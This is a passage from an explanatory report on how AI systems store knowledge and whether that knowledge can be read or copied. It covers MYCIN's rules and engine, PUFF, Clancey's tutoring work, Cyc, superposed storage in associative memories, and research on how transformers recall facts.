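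This suits an engine that tries every relevant rule. When someone adds a rule, the program puts it on the list for its conclusion, and they don't have to decide where it belongs among the others. The engine's one shortcut is to look first for a chain of rules that settles the question with certainty. If it finds one, it skips the rest of the list.

### EMYCIN and PUFF

If MYCIN's medical rules are really separate from its engine, the engine should also work with rules about another subject. In 1974, van Melle tested this by using a 1975 Pontiac service manual to write fifteen rules for diagnosing a faulty car horn, which he ran on the engine. As *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* explains, the project supported the claim that the engine was general, but it also revealed places where the programmers had built medical concepts into the code, which sometimes used "organism" to mean any cause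 of a problem. The horn was an easy test because its rules involved no uncertainty, so much of the machinery for weighing evidence went unused.

The team then built EMYCIN, short for Essential MYCIN, which kept the engine without the medical knowledge and added tools for writing new rules. *The Emycin Manual*, by van Melle, Scott and colleagues, includes a session in which a user creates a business adviser with a single rule: a company with a payroll problem and more than 1,000 employees should use a large computer. That rule is the program's only knowledge of business, and EMYCIN supplies everything else needed to run a consultation. When the user enters IBM, a payroll problem and ten million employees, the program recommends a large computer. When the user later asks about an inventory problem at Stanford, the program replies that it can't conclude anything.

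PUFF, a much more serious use of EMYCIN, interpreted breathing tests at Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. The physicians had considered such a program for several years but found it difficult to turn their criteria into a straightforward algorithm. *PUFF* (Aikins, Kunz and colleagues, 1983) describes how they and the Stanford researchers used EMYCIN to build a small system within a few months that worked very well on some of the abnormalities. The EMYCIN version reached 64 rules.

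One of these rules concerns mid-expiratory flow, the speed of the air in the middle of a forced breath out. If this flow is between 35% and 45% of its predicted value, and the total volume breathed out is above 80% of its predicted value, there is evidence of strength .5 for moderate airway obstruction. Aikins and colleagues print a report on a 69-year-old woman whose figures were 39% and 86%, so the rule would apply to her. Using her other results as well, PUFF diagnosed moderately severe obstruction of the type found in emphysema. A physician had dictated the same diagnosis four years earlier.

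To test the system, the team first ran it on 107 old cases and changed the rules until the physician who had supplied them was satisfied. They then stopped changing the program and gave it 144 new cases, which that physician and one from another hospital interpreted separately. Two diagnoses counted as agreeing if they differed by at most one degree of severity, except when one was "normal" and the other "mild".

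| | Agreement on 144 new cases |
|---|---|
| PUFF and its own expert | 96% |
| PUFF and the outside physician | 89% |
| The two physicians | 92% |

PUFF's diagnoses matched the outside physician's nearly as often as a human colleague's did. Nobody had an independent record of which diagnoses were correct, so these figures measure only agreement. The program also seems to have reproduced its own expert's diagnostic habits. He diagnosed a diffusion defect, a problem with the passage of gas from the lungs into the blood, in 53 cases, PUFF in 52, and the outside physician in 35.

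The hospital used PUFF for about ten patients a day. By the time of the 1983 paper, it had interpreted more than 4,000 cases, and the staff accepted about 85% of its reports without changes. Most of the others needed only a sentence comparing the results with an earlier visit, which PUFF could not represent.

### What the rule file leaves out

Someone who had MYCIN's rule file and nothing else would learn a lot of medicine from it. They could use it as a handbook, or write a new program to apply the rules. But the file doesn't fix what that program should conclude. Here are four engines that a sensible programmer might write, applied to the organism above with the same made-up second rule:

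| Certainty of several conditions | Certainty from two rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value (MYCIN) | a + b(1 − a) (MYCIN) | .74 |
| Product of the values | a + b(1 − a) | .69 |
| Lowest value | Larger of the two | .50 |
| Lowest value | Sum, up to a limit of 1 | .98 |

Differences like these can decide whether other rules apply. MYCIN treats a condition as false if its certainty is .2 or less, a threshold the designers chose by experiment. Suppose two weak rules each support a conclusion at .16. A third rule that depends on this conclusion fails if only one of them has been applied, but once both have, the certainty rises to .16 + .16 × .84 = .29 and the third rule can apply. In an engine that keeps only the larger value, the certainty would stay at .16 and the third rule would never apply.

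This also helps explain a disagreement about how independent the rules are. Van Melle saw it as an advantage that people could add, delete or modify a rule without drastically affecting the system's overall performance. Aikins and colleagues found that changing one rule in PUFF sometimes affected others in ways they hadn't expected. Both can be right, because each rule makes sense alone, but the engine adds its evidence to a shared total, which may cross a threshold that a rule elsewhere in the file depends on.

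Missing data cause more trouble than the numbers. If a doctor answered UNKNOWN, a rule that needed the answer normally had no effect, and the answer didn't count as evidence against the rule's conclusion. The original rule format also allowed an "else" clause, with another conclusion to draw if the rule's conditions were false. The engine ignored this clause too when it was uncertain whether the conditions were true. Someone who treated "unknown" as "false", as many database programs do, would get conclusions from these clauses that MYCIN never drew.

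The word "not" is ambiguous for the same reason. MYCIN has two tests, NOTSAME and THOUGHTNOT, that could each be read as "the organism isn't *E. coli*." By Shortliffe's definitions, NOTSAME holds whenever the certainty that the organism is *E. coli* is .2 or less, while THOUGHTNOT holds only when it is below −.2. With no evidence either way, the certainty is 0, so NOTSAME holds with full strength and THOUGHTNOT fails. If the evidence against *E. coli* has a strength of .5, NOTSAME still holds with full strength, but THOUGHTNOT holds with a strength of only .5.

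The file also doesn't show why a rule's conditions are in a particular order. "A and B" is logically the same as "B and A", but MYCIN's engine stops at the first condition that fails, so the order determines which questions the doctor has to answer. People writing new rules therefore generally put the most widely used attributes first, to eliminate unsuitable rules early. The engine also controls whether the rules or the doctor are consulted first. If the laboratory has identified an organism, MYCIN uses the doctor's answer instead of inferring the identity from the organism's shape and stain.

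The engine may even determine what a plain noun refers to. RULE124 applies to a streptococcus if "the site of the culture" is the throat, but a patient may have three cultures from different parts of the body. The engine finds the right one using a tree it keeps, which links each organism to the culture it came from. Other facts are in the store but outside the rules. A table gives the stain, shape and oxygen needs of every type of bacterium the program covers, and a separate list contains the parts of the body that are normally sterile. Many rules use the name STERILESITES, but someone with only the rules couldn't tell which sites it covers.

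### Copying a rule exactly

Anyone who moves a rule from one such system to another has to know these conventions in both. The MYCIN rule above stores its strength as .8, while PUFF's rule about mid-expiratory flow stores 500, which the English version gives as .5. If someone pasted MYCIN's .8 into PUFF without converting it to 800, the rule would have almost no effect. The same PUFF rule compares a quantity named FVC with 80, which is a percentage of the predicted value. A programmer who read the 80 as litres would have a condition that no patient could meet.

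Moving a rule into a program that uses probabilities is harder. MYCIN's .8 is a certainty factor, not an 80% chance that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. If it were a probability, the opposite claim would have a 20% chance, but MYCIN gives that claim a certainty factor of −.8. A factor of 0 also means something different from a probability of zero. The team had doctors enter their certainty as a whole number between −10 and 10, partly so that they wouldn't compare it with a probability. To copy the rule, someone would have to decide what the expert's .8 implies about how often such organisms turn out to be Enterobacteriaceae, which the number alone doesn't determine.

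PUFF's developers made a successful transfer of this kind. EMYCIN ran on a large research computer at Stanford, which wasn't practical for daily hospital work, so the team translated the rules into BASIC procedures for the hospital's own minicomputer. The hospital version grew to 400 rules. Aikins and colleagues credited the simplicity of EMYCIN's reasoning for making the translation feasible. The hospital's computer staff could then maintain the program themselves, but the two versions had become incompatible, and a change to one was sometimes difficult to make in the other.

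An approximate copy might be good enough for many purposes. In the consultation about the man with a fever, MYCIN recommended one drug for all four likely organisms, so an engine that ranked them slightly differently could well have given the same advice.

### From the encoding to the engine

Someone who understands how MYCIN encodes its knowledge is therefore close to being able to build an engine that uses it. To know exactly what a rule means, a person has to know how the engine handles certainties and missing data. A competent programmer who knows this and the five steps of the search has most of the specification for a new engine and could write one.

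People can also discover these conventions by watching the system, because the designers used a few simple operations and applied the same ones to every rule. For example, MYCIN gets .48 from certainties of 1.0, .8 and .6 and a rule strength of .8. An observer might think the engine had multiplied the three certainties and ignored the rule's strength, since that also gives .48. Raising the certainty about the organism's shape from .8 to .9 would reveal the mistake, because MYCIN's answer would stay at .48 while the product would rise to .54.

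The engine is small only in the sense that Shortliffe could draw its procedures for applying a rule and finding missing information as two flow charts, each small enough for a page. All of EMYCIN took up about 125,000 words of computer memory, more than the 80,000 or so that remained for the rules and the data of a consultation, but it also included the explanation program and the tools for writing and correcting rules.

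New medical rules came from physicians, not from the encoding or the engine. Usually, a physician stated a rule in English and a programmer turned it into LISP. Physicians who were new to the system often had trouble with backward chaining, so they had to learn something about how the engine worked before they could write good rules for it. PUFF was quick to build because the engine already existed and a physician was available who knew what a mid-expiratory flow of 39% means.

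## What readable facts leave out in a symbolic system

A physician who reads PUFF's rule about mid-expiratory flow can picture a patient struggling to breathe out, but the program has only a name, a number and a comparison. Readers easily miss this difference because the programmers chose names that people already understood.

### Replacing the names

The AI researcher Drew McDermott made fun of this habit in his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his complaint about "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL that describe what a programmer hopes the code will do. McDermott wanted a researcher who had called his main loop UNDERSTAND to rename it G0034 and see whether he could still convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding. According to Ireson-Paine's summary of McDermott's paper, which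 has the same title, McDermott spent three pages on the misuse of "is a" and admitted to making these mistakes himself.

One practice McDermott criticized was representing happiness by linking a node called HAPPINESS to a node called STATE-OF-MIND. As a test, he suggested replacing names in key places. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, proposes a stricter test in *Truly Part of You*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He replaces every English name with a random token and asks whether anyone can work out what the program is about. He thinks they can't: "If you delete the suggestive English names, they don't grow back."

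Here is the test applied to four facts:

| With English names | With random tokens | Another reading that fits |
|---|---|---|
| IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND) | G1(G2, G3) | Expansion is a change of size |
| IS-A(SADNESS, STATE-OF-MIND) | G1(G4, G3) | Contraction is a change of size |
| CAUSES(WINNING, HAPPINESS) | G5(G6, G2) | Heating causes expansion |
| CAUSES(LOSING, SADNESS) | G5(G7, G4) | Cooling causes contraction |

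The tokens fit a piece of metal as well as they fit a person's feelings. Even someone who knew the subject was feelings couldn't tell which token meant happiness and which meant sadness, because swapping G2 with G4 and G6 with G7 gives the same four statements.

The program still works with the new names, just as MYCIN still works when a programmer renames ROD. An inference engine can still derive that G6 causes some kind of G3. But that conclusion is useful only if somebody connects the tokens with the world. MYCIN's rules don't describe what a rod looks like, so laboratory staff had to recognise one under a microscope and a doctor had to type the word.

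A defender of symbolic systems can reply that four facts are far too few. Each new fact rules out some readings, and enough facts might leave only the right one. For example, ConceptNet's *state of mind*, a page from a public network of linked terms, lists happiness, freedom and "being old" as types of state of mind, and links the concept to words in Danish, Thai, Japanese and other languages. The foreign words wouldn't help, since the test replaces them too. But a large and irregular network probably has few tokens that could be swapped without changing its structure, and someone with a similar network that still had its names could identify many of the tokens by comparing the two structures.

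Arithmetic is the best case for this reply. Take a table of all the sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 100, and replace each number with its own random token. Zero is the only token that leaves every other token unchanged when added to it. Among the rest, one is the only token that isn't the sum of two non-zero tokens. One plus one gives two, two plus one gives three, and further sums identify every other token up to 200, so all the original names can be recovered from the table.

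However, the table doesn't settle what the tokens are about. It would also be a correct multiplication table for powers of two, since 2⁷ × 2⁶ = 2¹³. Any statements that are all true in one world can be reinterpreted in a similar way. We can pair each object in that world with an object in another world of the same size, then reinterpret each relation so that it holds between the partners of the objects it used to hold between. Every statement is still true, but now it is about the second world. Most such readings rely on contrived relations that nobody would want a word for, so a large body of facts can still narrow down the sensible readings a good deal.

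Adding more facts of this kind doesn't give a system the ability to recognise anything. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who has watched a beaver chew through a log will recognise the next one, whatever people call it, but someone who has only heard facts about "beavers" may not. A robot that has to find a beaver needs this ability, but a program that answers typed questions in its own vocabulary can manage without it, because its users recognise things for it.

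### Sums that somebody typed in

Yudkowsky also wrote *Artificial Addition*, a parable about a world where people add by instinct and have no idea how they do it. Their pocket calculators contain a giant table of sums for numbers up to a hundred, which experts typed in by hand. A typical entry is

Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen

If a user enters two hundred plus two hundred, the calculator displays "Error: Outrange".

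Anyone can read the entry, copy it into another calculator and get the right answer there. But if the entry is missing, the calculator can't work it out, and somebody has to type it in again. The calculator also can't use the entry to find seven plus seven. A table for every pair from 0 to 100 needs 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries, and the calculator can't use any of them to work out another.

Real computers can add large numbers because, as the essay mentions, they store a number as an ordered row of bits (32 in its example) and don't treat it as a single opaque token. The designer then needs a rule for only one column: add the two bits and any carry from the column to the right, write down the last bit of the result, and carry the rest. Seven is 0111 and six is 0110, so from right to left:

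1. 1 + 0 = 1. Write 1.
2. 1 + 1 = 10. Write 0 and carry 1.
3. 1 + 1 + 1 = 11. Write 1 and carry 1.
4. 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. Write 1.

The answer is 1101, or thirteen. The rule has only eight cases, one for each combination of two bits and a carry. Applied to 32 columns, it covers about 18 billion billion pairs of numbers.

In *Truly Part of You*, Yudkowsky turns this into a general test of knowledge by asking how you would regenerate an item if someone deleted it from your mind. The test is too strict for some facts. Someone who forgets that Nairobi is the capital of Kenya can't work it out by thinking and has to look it up. For facts like this, a builder needs a way to gather information. Sums are different because a short rule produces all of them, and the table leaves out that rule.

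The table might still help someone find the rule. A good learner who studied all 10,201 sums could probably work out how to add numbers outside the table, and schoolchildren memorise the sums of single digits before they learn to carry. But in both cases the learner or the teacher provides the method.

*Artificial Addition* also mocks people who hope to train a neural network to do arithmetic without understanding how the network does it. This criticism has aged badly, since engineers now routinely train networks to do things in ways nobody can fully explain, but the point about stored sums doesn't depend on it.

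### Chess endgame tables

The commenter interstice brought up chess endgame tables in the discussion of DanielFilan's go challenge, as a real example of tables that people can read easily but couldn't have worked out by hand. An endgame table covers every position with a certain small number of pieces on the board. For each position, it gives the result with best play, and usually the number of moves until checkmate or until the next capture or pawn move. A program can play these endings perfectly by looking up the position after each legal move and choosing the best move.

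To make a table, a computer works backwards from the final positions:

1. List every arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark each checkmate as lost for the side to move.
3. Mark a position as won if at least one legal move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
4. Mark a position as lost if there are legal moves but all of them lead to positions that are won for the opponent.
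5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there is nothing new to mark. The positions left over are draws.

A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the computer makes the smaller tables first.

With king and rook against king, there are 64 × 63 × 62 ways to place the three pieces and two choices of who moves, which makes 499,968 positions before the program removes the illegal ones. Each extra piece multiplies the total. The widely used Syzygy tables take up less than a gigabyte for endings with up to five pieces, roughly 150 gigabytes for six, and about 18 terabytes for seven. The seven-piece tables cover about 424 trillion positions, so after compression they average about a third of a bit per position.

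Someone who knows the file format can look up any of these positions. But the entries don't include the procedure that produced them, and none of them covers a position with eight pieces. A programmer making the eight-piece tables would use the seven-piece ones, because captures lead into them, but would still have to know how to work backwards. Someone who knows the rules of chess and the five steps above could make all the tables without having seen one, given enough computing time. In this report's notation, L is short enough to write on a page, while E takes up terabytes.

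A builder who only wants to play endings with up to seven pieces can copy the tables and add a look-up program, which is easy to write. The resulting system knows these endings perfectly. In this case, being able to read the stored knowledge is enough to build a system that knows, but only for positions that someone else has already calculated.

### The reasons behind MYCIN's rules

An endgame table may show that a position is a win in more than 500 moves, but it contains no reason a player could learn from. William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project in 1975, found a similar problem when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. His tutoring program, GUIDON, which was running by early 1979, combined those rules with about 200 others for conducting tutorials.

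Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, describes a test dialogue that changed his thinking. The student suggested that *Neisseria* bacteria might be causing a 34-year-old patient's infection, and gave the patient's age as the reason. GUIDON answered that the age was not evidence for this. Clancey was surprised, because MYCIN had a rule that made *Neisseria* a candidate for patients between 15 and 55. But the rule had other conditions that MYCIN hadn't fully evaluated yet. It had to work down from infection to meningitis to bacterial meningitis before considering any particular organism, while the student had guessed meningitis from partial information. GUIDON would have replied that whatever the student said next wasn't sufficient.

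GUIDON couldn't have accepted every condition in a relevant rule as a reason. Another rule says that if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic, *Diplococcus* may be the cause. The age condition stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, and only the alcoholism is evidence. Both conditions have the same form in MYCIN, so a reader can't tell which one is evidence without already knowing some medicine.

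In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of an article from 1983, Clancey divides what was missing into three kinds of knowledge:

- Strategy is the plan for deciding what to consider next, such as looking at common causes of a disease before unusual ones. When several of MYCIN's rules bear on the same question, the engine tries them in the order in which people entered them.
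- Structure is the way concepts relate to each other. MYCIN's knowledge base never explicitly says that *E. coli* is a bacterium.
- Support is the reason why a rule is correct.

His best-known example of missing support is a rule not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug builds up in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor who knows this can break the rule when the infection might kill the child and tetracycline would save them. MYCIN's rule contains only the age and the prohibition. Wallis and Shortliffe mention a similar gap in a rule that pairs carbenicillin with another type of antibiotic but leaves out the fact that the two drugs strengthen each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections.

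The certainty factors also contain unstated judgements. According to Clancey, the numbers in the causal rules generally mix how likely a diagnosis is with how important it is to consider when choosing a treatment, so a reader who sees .4 beside *E. coli* can't separate the two.

When Clancey's team asked the physicians for the missing reasons behind rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't explain why the rules were correct, or answered slowly and tentatively. He concluded that experts leave out steps that rarely change from case to case. Some explanations that doctors learn are false. Medical students long used the idea that bacteria eat glucose to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. Researchers later discredited that explanation, but the association is still useful.

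MYCIN therefore didn't need these reasons to perform well on ordinary cases, nor would anyone need them to build another MYCIN. But they matter in unusual cases. When a form of meningitis from California's San Joaquin Valley appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area, among people who hadn't visited the valley, doctors could attribute it to freak winds that had carried the organism there. A rule linking the disease to travel would have missed these patients. MYCIN could also give advice that would fail in practice. If a user reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. That would presumably kill the bacteria, but without urgent treatment for fluid loss, the patient would probably die long before the course was over.

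Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt the medical knowledge as a new program, NEOMYCIN. It contains an explicit tree of diseases, including ones that a doctor might confuse with meningitis. It keeps the medical facts separate from a general diagnostic procedure, which has its own rules. One of these rules is, roughly, to pursue a disease's unusual causes if it has any. When the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up the label "unusual causes" and finds three groups of bacteria to consider. Someone who wants to know why the program asks a question can now read the strategy behind it.

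Clancey spent many hours with the people who had written MYCIN's rules to establish what each condition was for, because he couldn't learn all of it by reading the rules more carefully. These conversations were a second round of knowledge acquisition, and the rules served mainly as a list of things to ask about.

Writing more down also created problems. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, gives the example of a strategy to ask general questions before specific ones. If programmers replace it with the exact conditions that make it worthwhile, such as being in a hurry or dealing with a rare finding, the program must store how common each finding is and check whether the doctor is in a hurry. It will also stop using the strategy when those conditions aren't quite met, even if the strategy might have helped.

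In the same article, Clancey remembers labelling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He later decided that a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

### Cyc

MYCIN covered one branch of medicine, so its failures might have come only from having too few facts. Douglas Lenat tested that possibility with Cyc, a much larger project he started in 1984 to write down the everyday knowledge that people rarely state, in a form that an inference engine could use.

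Lenat based his case for Cyc on his earlier program EURISKO, which searched for new concepts and rules of thumb. He concluded that AI programs learn slowly mainly because they have so little knowledge, and that researchers had paid too much attention to program design. He therefore wanted people to enter knowledge by hand until Cyc had enough to ask good questions, read, and learn for itself. He also thought researchers should build one large store of knowledge together instead of starting every project from scratch.

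By the usual estimates, Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions and took around 2,000 person-years and $200 million. These figures are rough because Cycorp, the private company that owns Cyc, has never released most of the knowledge base. A single general method of inference was too slow for a store of this size, so the developers added more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules to the inference engine. Someone who could read every assertion in Cyc would still have to do far more engineering than MYCIN's engine required before a program could use them to answer questions at a useful speed.

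In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about Cyc as part of a long debate on how AI would develop. Hanson, an economist who also expected AI systems to trade what they had learned, found Lenat's view reasonable. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, since no sensible team would want to enter it all again. Yudkowsky denied that Cyc knew anything about the world. But he admired EURISKO, which Lenat had also written, and Hanson pointed out that anyone who thought so highly of it should take seriously the lesson Lenat had drawn from it.

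Hanson's prediction failed. The leading AI systems of the following years learned from huge amounts of text and other data, and their developers didn't build them on Cyc. That alone doesn't prove Yudkowsky right, because they might have avoided Cyc over its price, its licence or the difficulty of converting its format, even if its knowledge was good.

Yudkowsky's claim is also too strong if knowing means using stored information to answer correctly across many situations. Cyc could derive answers that nobody had typed in. For example, the Cleveland Clinic used it to help medical researchers turn English questions into searches of patient records. Cycorp has continued to sell Cyc-based software to businesses. In such areas, Cyc and its engine form a system that knows things, though it depends on people and databases to connect its terms with actual patients.

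His argument about where the knowledge came from was stronger. Cyc's staff had to notice each thing that everyone takes for granted and then find a form for it, and a readable form could still be unsuitable. In January 1990, Cyc's statements about emotions treated each emotion as a property of one person, so a user could record that somebody felt hatred but not whom they hated. Anyone who read the statements could see the problem, but a person still had to notice it and rewrite them.

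The most important part of Lenat's plan was that Cyc would eventually take over this work. His idea that knowledge makes learning easier may well be right. But Hanson acknowledged that by 2011, after more than 25 years of data entry, Cyc had a lot of content and still didn't learn fast. He suggested that it might need more content, or that Lenat had chosen the wrong content or the wrong format, but he couldn't tell which, even though he could read everything in Cyc.

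## How neural networks store facts and how much of this can be read

Cyc stores each assertion as a separate statement, so anyone can look up a particular one, whereas a neural network mixes its facts together in the same weights. Researchers worked out the mathematics of the simplest case of this mixing in the early 1970s, and an example with three facts is small enough to do by hand.

### Three facts in four numbers

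A linear associative memory is a matrix of weights that links pairs of vectors. In each pair, the key k stands for a question and the value v for its answer. To store a pair, the builder multiplies every number in the value by every number in the key, which gives a small matrix, vkᵀ. Adding up these matrices gives the memory:

W = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ

To read an answer, multiply W by a key. If kⱼ has length one, its product with itself is 1, so

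Wkⱼ = Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · kⱼ) = vⱼ + the sum of (kᵢ · kⱼ)vᵢ over every i except j

The output is the right value plus interference from every other stored value, in proportion to the overlap between that value's key and the key in use. Keys at right angles don't overlap, so they cause no interference, but a two-dimensional space has room for only two such keys. A third fact's key must overlap with at least one of the others.

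Here are three facts in two dimensions, with made-up vectors:

| Country | Key | Capital | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | (0.8, 0.6) | Nairobi | (1, −1) |
| Japan | (−0.6, 0.8) | Tokyo | (−1, 1) |
| Peru | (0.28, 0.96) | Lima | (1, 1) |

The top row of W is 1.68 and 0.76, and the bottom row is −1.12 and 1.16. Each number is the sum of three contributions. For example, 1.68 is 0.80 from Kenya, 0.60 from Japan and 0.28 from Peru.

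Kenya's key has an overlap of 0 with Japan's and 0.8 with Peru's. Reading it therefore gives (1, −1) + 0.8 × (1, 1) = (1.8, −0.2), which is Nairobi with a good deal of Lima mixed in. To choose an answer, the reader multiplies the output by each capital's value, coordinate by coordinate, adds up the results and picks the highest score:

| Question | Output | Nairobi | Tokyo | Lima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
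| Kenya | (1.8, −0.2) | **2.0** | −2.0 | 1.6 |
| Japan | (−0.4, 1.6) | −2.0 | **2.0** | 1.2 |
| Peru | (1.2, 0.8) | 0.4 | −0.4 | **2.0** |

None of the outputs equals the right value, but the right capital always scores highest. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as storing a set of facts if, for every key, the right value scores higher than all the others, so this model meets the definition.

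This is superposed storage, meaning that the three facts share all four weights. Someone who had only the weights couldn't work out what they store, because other facts would produce the same matrix. For example, two facts would produce it if one had the key (1, 0) and the value (1.68, −1.12), and the other had the key (0, 1) and the value (0.76, 1.16). To read the memory, a person also needs the codes for the countries and capitals, which the matrix doesn't contain.

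Interference is much less of a problem in spaces with many dimensions, because random keys there are nearly at right angles. Two random vectors of length one, with 1,000 numbers each, typically have an overlap of about 0.03. Suppose a memory of this size holds 10,000 random pairs of keys and values, all of length one. The right value then scores about 1, while a wrong one typically scores within about 0.1 of zero and rarely exceeds 0.5. The memory works well with ten times as many facts as dimensions, but each of its million weights contains a little of all 10,000 facts.

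An MLP layer can reduce interference further, because it applies a function between its two matrices. In the example, the first matrix could have one unit per country. Each unit would compute the overlap between the input and its own key, subtract 0.8, and turn negative results into zero. Only the matching unit would respond, so the second matrix would output only the right capital. But this takes one unit per fact, so a network with more facts than units has to share its units among them.

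### An argument from two small networks

Philosophers were arguing about superposed storage, in which the same weights hold many facts, long before large language models existed. In 1990 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon used two tiny networks to argue that if human memory works this way, people don't have beliefs in the ordinary sense.

Their Network A had 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output, with 73 weights and biases in total. They trained it on 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur" and "cats have paws", until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also generalized to propositions it hadn't been trained on, accepting "cats have legs" and rejecting "cats have scales". They then trained Network B on the same propositions plus one more, and found that its weights differed from Network A's throughout.

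The argument has three steps:

1. People ordinarily think of beliefs as separate items, each of which may or may not play a part on a given occasion. Inspector Clouseau might conclude that the butler is lying because he believes that the village hotel is closed, because he believes that the morning train isn't running, or for both reasons.
2. In Network A, many weights and units take part in every answer, and each helps to encode many propositions. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether one particular stored proposition affected an answer.
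3. If human memory works like Network A, nothing in it corresponds to beliefs as people ordinarily understand them, so there are no beliefs.

The second step matters most for copying knowledge, because copying one item means extracting one proposition from a store without the others. The comparison with Network B supports that step less than it seems to. Two networks trained on the same 16 propositions from different random starting weights would also differ throughout, so the differences don't show how Network B stores the seventeenth.

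Frances Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995) accepted that these networks have no separate part for each proposition, but argued that a stored proposition can still have effects of its own. She pointed out that a gene can cause sickle cell anaemia even if its chemical structure has no special role in the laws of biochemistry. Likewise, a belief could be spread over a thousand weights and still make someone pick up the phone. Egan also thought it should be possible to change one proposition in such a network by adjusting many weights at once. She cited a simple network from Forster and Saidel's *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), which presents it as a counterexample to the original argument. Defenders of that argument replied that the parts of this network with separate effects weren't truly distributed.

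Andy Clark proposed testing whether a belief caused an action by asking whether the person would still have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and phones for help would still have phoned without believing that cats have fur, but not without believing that there had been a crash. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, objected that this test fails when a person has two sufficient reasons. Clouseau reached his conclusion by thinking of the train, but if he hadn't known about it, he might have remembered the hotel and concluded the same thing. By then Stich had come to doubt the original conclusion for a different reason. He thought that even if ordinary psychology is badly wrong about beliefs, there may be no fact about whether beliefs exist.

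The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another reply, which is that networks of this type are too weak to model human thought because they pass signals in only one direction and can't explain even short-term memory.

Some critics suggested looking for separate beliefs in the activations. "Dogs have fur" produces its own pattern in Network A's four hidden units, and that pattern could encode it. Ramsey and his co-authors answered that the pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar distinction for current AI systems, with long-standing beliefs in the weights and active judgements in the activations.

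Ramsey, Stich and Garon conceded that they had no proof that a hidden, item-by-item code was impossible, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. Whether trained networks have such a code is therefore an empirical question, and researchers have since looked for one in networks with billions of weights.

### How a transformer recalls a fact

Researchers have traced what happens when a language model completes a sentence such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The work in the middle and later layers depends on attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, each with its own queries, keys and values. In Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, recall goes roughly like this:

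1. The model turns each token into a vector. At this point, the vector for "Jordan" contains nothing about "Michael", so it could refer to many people.
2. The first two attention layers copy information about "Michael" to the "Jordan" position.
3. The next few MLP layers respond to the combination of names and add what the model knows about this person to the vector, including his sport.
4. Information about the relation, "plays the sport of", reaches the last position in the sentence.
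5. Attention heads in the middle and later layers look back from the last position to "Jordan" and carry the sport across, so that the model predicts "basketball".

The MLP layers in step 3 add facts before any information about the question reaches them. The words "plays the sport of" come after the name, and a position in this type of model only receives information from earlier positions. The model therefore has to retrieve many facts about Jordan and select among them later.

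Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that a language model recalls a fact by adding together the contributions of several independent mechanisms. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", one mechanism might favour anything connected with the Colosseum, such as Rome and Italy, and another might favour countries in general, such as Italy and France. Only Italy gets support from both. The selection is imprecise, and some attention heads pass on an athlete's sport even when the question is about something else. The correct answer then depends on the other contributions outweighing the sport.

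Researchers developed this account between 2021 and 2023. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that MLP layers work as memories, with the rows of the first matrix as keys and the columns of the second as values.

In the same year, Damai Dai and colleagues looked for individual "knowledge neurons", units in the MLP layers that hold a particular fact. They scored each unit by increasing its activation from zero to its usual value in small steps and adding up the resulting changes in the probability of the right answer. Units that respond to the wording of a sentence can also score highly, so they used several phrasings of each fact and kept the units that scored well on most of them.

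Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find out which layers matter most, using a method they called causal tracing (2022):

1. Run the model on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that it no longer predicts "Seattle".
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one of the saved activations. If the model predicts "Seattle" again, that activation carries important information.

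In causal tracing, restoring activations in the model's middle MLP layers had the strongest effect, at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring an activation identifies a point that the information passes through, but the weights that store the fact may be elsewhere. Bau Lab's *Factual Association*, a web page on this research, describes later experiments that changed facts by editing weights outside the locations that causal tracing identified.

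The five steps above mostly follow a 2023 paper by Geva, Jasmijn Bastings, Katja Filippova and Amir Globerson, who traced how information moves through the model. Even in their account, the MLP layers aren't the only store. *Literature Review*, a summary of their paper, describes attention heads that lead from Beats Music to its owner, Apple, and notes that the heads' weights may encode this link. This makes it hard to separate the weights that store a fact from those that retrieve it, as with Kenya and Nairobi in the first section.

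### The attempt to read the lookup

The steps above show which layers look up Jordan's sport, but not how their weights do it. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to find out, and deliberately chose a very narrow task. They studied how Pythia 2.8B matches 1,500 athletes to baseball, basketball or American football.

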